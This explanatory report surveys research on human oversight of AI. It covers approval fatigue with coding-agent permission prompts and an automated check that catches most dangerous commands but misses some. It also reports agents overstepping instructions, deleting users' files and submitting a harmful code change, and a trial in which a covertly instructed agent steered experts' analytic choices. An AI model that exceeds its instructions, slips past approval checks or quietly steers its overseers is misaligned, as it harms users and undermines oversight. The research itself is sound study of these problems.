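Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone and how well they did it together. Since the experiments used different measures, the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the formula is:

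g = (average result together − average result of the comparison) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means that the combination of person and AI did better by half a standard deviation, a measure of how much results typically vary. The combination did substantially better than people alone (g = +0.64) but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, it would have been better to leave the task to the better of the two.

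The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Performance fell by 0.27 on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. It rose by 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, although this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

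In one of the experiments, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone got 55 per cent of the reviews and 81 per cent of the birds right. With the AI, they got 69 per cent of the reviews and 90 per cent of the birds right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

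A little algebra shows what such a reviewer has to achieve. Suppose the AI gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those mistakes, but also spoils a share s of the answers that were right. The change in accuracy is:

gain = c · e − s · (1 − e)

In the bird task, the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time (e = 0.27) and accuracy rose by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled four more answers in every hundred than they corrected. To break even when the AI is wrong 27 per cent of the time, a reviewer has to be 2.7 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the reviewer has to be 49 times as likely. So reviewers find it harder to improve on a more accurate AI. The check can still be worthwhile if an uncaught mistake does much more harm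 than a spoiled answer, as it would in a missile launch.

Newer AI systems outperform people at many more tasks than the systems in these experiments did. If the pattern still holds, adding a person now reduces accuracy for more decisions. The pattern may not hold everywhere, because results varied greatly between experiments. The researchers could also include only tasks that both a person and an AI could do alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI from the start. Those showed a gain on average, but they were too few to settle whether dividing the task works better.

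Explaining the AI's output or displaying its confidence made no significant difference on average. This is a reason to doubt one of Dratsch's suggestions, reported by RSNA, the radiologists' professional society, that doctors be shown the probability of each possible answer. A well-designed display might still help in a particular job.

### Overseers of a discriminatory program

Human oversight has purposes besides accuracy, and under the EU's AI Act these include protecting people's fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in the summer of 2023 and published its full report in January 2025. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

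The researchers first had 528 people play applicants. As job applicants, they added up numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a sum that tripled in value and chose how much to repay. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals from Italy and Germany chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did the sums or how much that applicant repaid. A third had no AI advice, and another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" program that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

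The professionals were as likely to follow the generic program as the fair one. They favoured women when they worked without AI, showed no such preference with the fair program, and discriminated against women and Italians with the generic one. The fair program did not remove the bias by nationality, partly because Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

Even when the program gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the programs too rarely to earn more than the group without AI, but often enough that the generic program reversed the direction of their gender bias. Reviewers can therefore reject much of the advice they get without correcting its flaws.

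The participants knew about the discrimination but did not correct it. They had a financial reason to accept it, because most would have earned more by following either program every time, and nobody paid them for being fair. In later interviews, 13 of them said that in their real jobs they saw themselves as representing their employers and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Sterz and colleagues' condition that an overseer needs fitting intentions applies here, but the participants' intentions came at least partly from the job.

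The experiment used a simple program, small payments and invented jobs, so it cannot show how often real recruiters would act this way. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) still concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends setting clear guidelines on when to override an AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

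### Four conditions at work

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) points out that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits. Her study of the Polish job centres found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also shaped how clerks supervised the system. Time, independent information, feedback and the burden of disagreeing seem to explain much of the difference between the screeners in Allegheny County and the Polish clerks or Cigna's doctors. But these workplaces also differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied all four conditions separately in one workplace.

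Time per case limits what a reviewer can do. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's doctors could not have caught a mistake that could be found only by reading the file. More time helps only if reviewers use it to examine the case, and the radiologists spent less time looking at an image when the AI had marked nothing.

*Independent information* gives reviewers something to check the algorithm's output against. The Allegheny screeners had the call and the original records, and van Terheyden's outside reviewer had his medical record. This evidence did not depend on the incorrect score or code. A mammogram is less independent than it seems once the AI has suggested a rating, because the suggestion affects where the radiologist looks and what they expect to find.

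The effect of *obstacles to disagreeing* is harder to judge. Allegheny's screeners overrode a third of the mandatory investigations even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, so reviewers can have real influence despite some obstacles. That approval was a routine step before the decision, whereas the Polish clerks feared blame afterwards. Dratsch recommends making the users of an AI feel accountable for their decisions. This should help if they have to answer for wrong agreements as well as wrong overrides, but if they have to justify only overrides, it gives them another reason to agree with the computer.

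*Feedback on errors* has the least evidence behind it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that without it they could not judge the AI's performance or their own, but the experiment did not test whether feedback would have helped. In most workplaces, reviewers also get feedback on only some of their decisions. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the doctors would learn nothing about any mistakes among the other 285,000. In Allegheny County, a visit could show that an investigation had been unnecessary, but no social worker visited the families whose cases the screeners had dropped.

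## Approving the actions of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An insurer's doctor makes one decision about each claim, but someone supervising an AI agent may have to make hundreds during a single task. Each decision interrupts the work the agent was meant to take over. Programmers ran into this problem first because they were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Where the permission prompt sits

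A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software, called a harness, that converts some of the text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new text.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent might search the code for the payment functions, read four files, run the shop's tests, change two lines and run the tests again. In a *permission prompt*, the harness shows the programmer an action the model has requested and waits for an answer before carrying it out, as at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the programmer refuses, the harness doesn't carry out the action and the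 agent has to find another way.

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, required the user's approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users could write *allow-rules*, which let certain kinds of command run without an approval prompt, or switch the prompts off.

A programmer who checks only the finished code can miss damage the agent did while working on it. An agent could delete the shop's order records while looking for the fault and still repair the two lines perfectly.

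### From operator to observer

How often a person has to decide depends on the agent's design. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five roles that a user can have. They illustrate all five with the same agent and the same request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022:

| Role | What the agent does | What the user does |
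|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the research and does most of it |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Does the research and asks for advice along the way | Gives advice and requests changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires approval | Supplies what is missing, and approves or refuses |
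| Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read a log and switch the agent off |

The model and its tools are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose how independent an agent will be, however capable it is. An observer is on the loop only if the off-switch can stop the agent in time. It could stop an agent writing a report that takes an hour, but probably not one making a payment that takes a second.

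A programmer who gets a prompt for every command is an approver, but a much busier one than Feng and colleagues describe. Their approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Even with these less frequent requests, Feng and colleagues see two unsolved problems. An agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential, and users who have lost interest may approve them without care. Feng and colleagues also note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to produce a risky result, it is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

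Users also influence how much control they keep over agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much independence they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities only 2 per cent. Most of the variation came from neither, but a developer's general habits clearly mattered more than the kind of work.

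### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models to examine how these habits develop. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions.

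Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per *turn*, the period from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent.

Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being in the loop to being on it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) gives this some support. Developers in that study also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it and reviewed the results, all of which a count of approvals would miss.

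A less reassuring reading is that experienced users stop checking the agent's actions and interrupt more for other reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that its default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. An agent that doesn't have to wait for approval also makes more progress in the wrong direction before anyone interrupts it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, since those who disliked the agent probably gave up earlier.

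Most interruptions appear to steer the agent's work. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

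Both readings can be true of the same person. A programmer may notice at once that the agent is editing the wrong page, yet miss a command that deletes a backup. Like an override rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through.

Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge cited experiments in which people could not watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. An agent's screen shows more activity, but little of it needs a response.

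### Approving without reading

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with approving many similar requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The high rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, because most commands are harmless. In the February study, only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through Anthropic's public interface appeared to be irreversible.

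Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast with single commands as a sign that people examine plans more closely. Part of the difference may be that a sensible plan might still not be what the user wants, while a command to list some files is very unlikely to be wrong. Plans are also easier to judge. The programmer at the online shop could see from a plan that the agent would rewrite the payment page when the fault is in the database, which the individual commands would reveal only gradually.

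Developers' own accounts are better evidence of fatigue. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to say this than the rest (61 per cent against 67 per cent). Twenty-one per cent of developers said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely, and 36 per cent said the same of requests to use the internet or an outside service.

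Developers who knew about the dangers tended to be less careful. Of those who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the gap remained. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

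People accept the risk of letting AI agents act without approval largely because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Reading 300 prompts takes 50 minutes at ten seconds each and ten hours at two minutes each, and the agent is idle during that time. Licklider worried in 1960 about an expensive computer waiting for one person to think. The user of a coding agent can avoid that wait by turning the prompts off with a click. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without a prompt.

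Extra time would not always help, because a prompt may not show what the user needs to know. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect on the files clear. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't display.

People may not realise that they lack the evidence they need to judge an agent's work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often did not obtain the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although they found defects much more often in some than in others. Because they were actively checking, fatigue alone cannot explain why they missed defects.

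A tired user can also make a lasting decision by clicking "don't ask again". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that software should not treat it as a stable preference. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands to run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

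Reviewers of finished code show a similar change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines. The increase followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell. The data suggest that reviewers looked less closely at agents' work, but cannot show how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

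### One dangerous command per session

None of these studies measured a catch rate for dangerous commands. Anthropic did so in an experiment that it published in August 2026.

The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in a workspace built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers changed only the displayed text, so approving the prompt did no damage.

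The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

The check is part of what Anthropic calls auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and decides whether the next action may run. It does not see the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken one cannot influence the decision. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without this check. A quick filter first screens other actions, and the model reasons at greater length only about those the filter flags.

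Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These numbers also suggest that requiring a person's approval as well as the check's would add little protection. Testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. People and the check seem to have found many of the same commands difficult. People could add more if they saw only a few prompts and knew that each was unusually risky, but the experiment did not test this.

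The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, the decline is consistent with approval fatigue and with the earlier research on how easily people miss rare targets.

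### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000

Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. At the testers' overall rate, people would stop one or two of the ten. At the late-session rate, they would have only about a 40 per cent chance of stopping even one. The automated check would stop about nine.

If people also rejected 3 per cent of all prompts, as Claude Code's users do, they would reject 300. At most ten of the rejected actions could be dangerous, so at least 290 would be safe. Many of those rejections might still be sensible, for example if the agent was about to edit the wrong file. But a manager who saw 300 rejections might think the reviewers were protecting the company well, when they had stopped only one or two of the dangerous commands.

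The check's mistakes on safe actions also matter, because a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands and been useless. Anthropic did not report how often the check blocked safe actions in the August study. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate it would block about 40 of the 9,990 safe commands here as well as nine dangerous ones, so roughly four in five blocks would be mistakes.

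That may be a worthwhile trade-off. A wrong block does little harm because the agent usually tries another approach, while one dangerous command could delete a company's records. But the 0.4 per cent figure comes from an older version of the check and from one company's staff, so it is only a rough guide to how often the current version wrongly blocks an action.

### Reasons for caution

It is hard to say whether 13.6 per cent is too low or too high for real work. Anthropic's testers had none of their own files at stake, and a programmer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester also met a dangerous command within a single session. In the example of 10,000 prompts, the dangerous ones come a thousand prompts apart on average, and people would probably miss even more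 of them.

People did much better in an independent experiment where dubious actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked those seven 59.6 per cent of the time.

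That average understates how well the participants judged the agent's actions. Thirty of the 34 let it telephone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that does little harm, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the telephone call, participants blocked about 68 per cent of the unrequested actions.

Rarity cannot explain the whole gap, because Yan's experiment differed from Anthropic's in several other ways. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and each prompt described the action in ordinary words, including any recipient or amount of money. They had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Yan's result shows that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well under favourable conditions. Anthropic measured how people behaved during routine coding rather than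 what a careful reviewer could achieve.

Anthropic made this distinction when it first described auto mode. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check was "arguably a regression". The August result therefore counts more against careless approval than against human approval in general.

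Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agents work for longer. It reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though they may already have been more productive. A research firm recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the 89 per cent result also depends on which commands count as "clearly dangerous". If they closely resembled the commands that the check was built to block, the result would overstate how well the check works.

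For evidence from real use, the company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the rates of harm in ordinary use.

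In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not make them safe. But he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past the check, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Confirmation matters because a weakness in the check would affect everyone who uses it.

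Even so, a human refusal can be decisive. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the maintainer of an open-source project rejected an agent's harmful code change. But AISI's *Incident Report* warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### The change of default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to choose it, though the company planned to make it their default later. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps from the following week. Users who had already chosen a different setting kept it.

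Users who once approved each command now let most of them run without approval, though they can still interrupt the agent, read its work afterwards or switch the prompts back on. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

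Given the two catch rates, the new default is probably safer for people who were clicking through prompts, and certainly safer for those who had turned off both prompts and checks. It is worse for the few who read every command carefully, unless they change the setting.

The new arrangement also gives people fewer prompts to answer, but Yan's experiment offers little sign that this makes them more attentive to each one. In another version of the simulated day, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. The 44 people in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, a slightly smaller share than the group that had seen all 18 actions.

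## AI assistants that shape the judgement and skill of their supervisors, 2025 and 2026

Someone answering a permission prompt judges one action just before it happens. By then, the agent may have spent an hour explaining the problem to them and recommending solutions. That advice can influence how they judge the agent's work, and long reliance on AI may weaken the skills they need to check it.

### A coin flip behind the advice

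Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when experts use agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial of that assumption. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences, a dataset to analyse with Claude Code.

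Each participant played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidised an advice service for farms that wanted it. The analysts had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The board was looking for a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions involved, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend:

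| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each dollar of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Every farm equally |
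| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) used a coin flip to determine which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option. It had to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly favoured the other option. The participants did not know about the coin, and none of them guessed that anyone had set the agent's views.

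On the first four decisions, the participants chose the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time. A coin toss had decided which option the agent favoured, so without the agent's influence they would have chosen that option about 50 per cent of the time.

The effect is larger than the gap between 50 and 86 suggests. Call the two options A and B, and suppose the agent favours A in 100 decisions and B in another 100. If people follow it 86 per cent of the time, they choose A 86 times in the first hundred and only 14 times in the second. Reversing the agent's preference therefore changes the share who choose A by 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. In general:

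effect = 2 × agreement − 1

The formula still holds if one option is more popular. If people chose A 96 times when the agent favoured A and 24 times when it favoured B, they would have followed the agent in 96 + 76 = 172 of the 200 decisions, which is again 86 per cent. The difference is again 72 points.

If nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it, the coin toss determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, people would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured. The agent favoured that option in half of those cases, so people agreed with it in 72 + 14 = 86 decisions.

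Participants who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other one. When the agent agreed with them, they switched perhaps 7 per cent of the time, a difference of 53 percentage points.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was less clear. When it argued for a recommendation, the share of people who made that recommendation rose by 17 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.069). The study had only 50 people, so the true effect could be zero or substantial.

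The four earlier decisions may have mattered more. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations knowing only which options the agent had favoured in those decisions, compared with 61 per cent if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent but yield per dollar by only 1 per cent. Whoever picks the measure then largely settles whether the service passes the board's test. Herdagdelen and colleagues describe the analysis behind the 82 per cent figure as exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86 per cent.

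### Influence the analysts did not mention

Afterwards the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

These answers do not prove that the participants were unaware of the agent's influence. Someone who asks an analyst why she measured yield per hectare wants to know her reason rather than who suggested it, and people can honestly adopt an argument they heard from someone else. The 52 per cent may also have been partly right, because the agent's direct effect on the recommendation is uncertain. But a manager who read only these justifications would have had little idea how much the agent contributed. Turner concludes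 that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Experts denied this kind of influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

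The first figure or proposal people encounter pulls their later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In 77 per cent of the decisions in the farming trial, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, according to Cornelißen. In 39 per cent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

A human colleague who spoke first might have had as much influence, but a colleague usually advises one team, while a single model can advise thousands. When the researchers ran the agent without telling it what to favour, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. If ten teams studied the same question with that agent and followed it as often as these analysts did, about eight of them would probably agree on each decision, and readers could mistake the agreement for eight independent opinions.

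### How far to trust the trial

The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent might present both options more often. They used a single task with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 50.

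According to Cornelißen, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which results it gives, and this safeguard is weaker if a third of the participants have already started. The late registration is a reason for caution about borderline results, such as the 17-point one. It hardly threatens the main finding, because coin flips determined what the agent favoured and no reasonable choice of method would make a 72-point difference disappear.

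Expertise may help more when an answer can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. An expert can recognise an invalid solution, but in the farming trial both options were valid. As Cornelißen points out, checking only for errors would reveal nothing wrong with such a decision.

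### When following good advice costs control

Working with the agent may well have been sensible. A few people chose to do the task without it, and IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because people chose whether to use the agent, those who worked alone may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with. Still, the gap in flaws is so large that the agent plausibly prevented many mistakes.

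The agent could have prevented those mistakes without also making the four decisions. An analyst who lets it write the code gives up little control as long as she can test whether the code works. Testing cannot settle whether she should measure yield per hectare or per dollar, because that depends on whether the cooperative cares more about the size of the harvest or about its costs. The board, or an analyst who knows what the board wants, should make that choice, but in the trial it was usually made by coin toss.

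On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people are responsible for a coin toss they knowingly rely on, but the analysts did not know they were relying on one. A patient who follows her doctor's advice on which drug to take knows that she is deferring and has good reason to think that doctors understand drugs better than she does, so she keeps control in an important sense. The analysts had similar reasons to trust the agent's code, but no such reason to prefer its choice between two defensible measures to their own, and many may not have noticed that they were deferring.

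Deference does more harm when the expert's job is to provide a second opinion. The analysts could have decided differently and their decisions determined the result, so their oversight was not nominal in the usual sense. But an expert who has taken her view from the agent adds little by approving its recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI safety research, where scientists may use AI agents to help them judge whether AI is safe.

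### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Even an AI that people have good reason to trust needs occasional checks, and checking takes skill. The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the 648 later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

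A six-point fall within three months would be alarming if lost skill explained all of it, but the study was observational. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier in the later one, which had 1,382 examinations, including those done with AI. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, also below the rate before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, so a change in patients or workload may have lowered the later rates both with and without AI. Alternatively, the doctors may have lost skill, and the AI may have made up for only part of the loss. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, or show whether the doctors would have regained their earlier rate with more practice.

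Bainbridge worried about people who never acquire a skill as well as those who lose it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used the programming language Python at least once a week for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the full solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults, reading code and understanding the concepts.

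The engineers with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without it, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill people most need to check an AI's code. The engineers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that they learned by resolving them.

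Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
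| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent, much the same as those who had no AI. The 12 in the first three averaged about 33 per cent. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the engineers were not assigned to these patterns, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The groups were also tiny.

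The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it does not show what the engineers would have known after months of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin also told them to work as fast as they could, which discourages learning, although a deadline at work may do the same. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, a much weaker tool than the coding agents of late 2026. A newer agent needs less help, so its user might have even less to learn from.

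The work people produce with AI may not show whether they have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces does not prevent people from using AI, but two international contests that some users enter ban it and supervise competitors in person. On Codeforces, a programmer who uses AI to practise better can produce the same work as one who uses it instead of practising. Yao found patterns consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of programmer and excluding the second.

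Many developers nevertheless feel that AI has extended their abilities. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, 37 per cent of whom described doing work they could not do before. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. The survey could not establish how much of the new work they could now do without AI.

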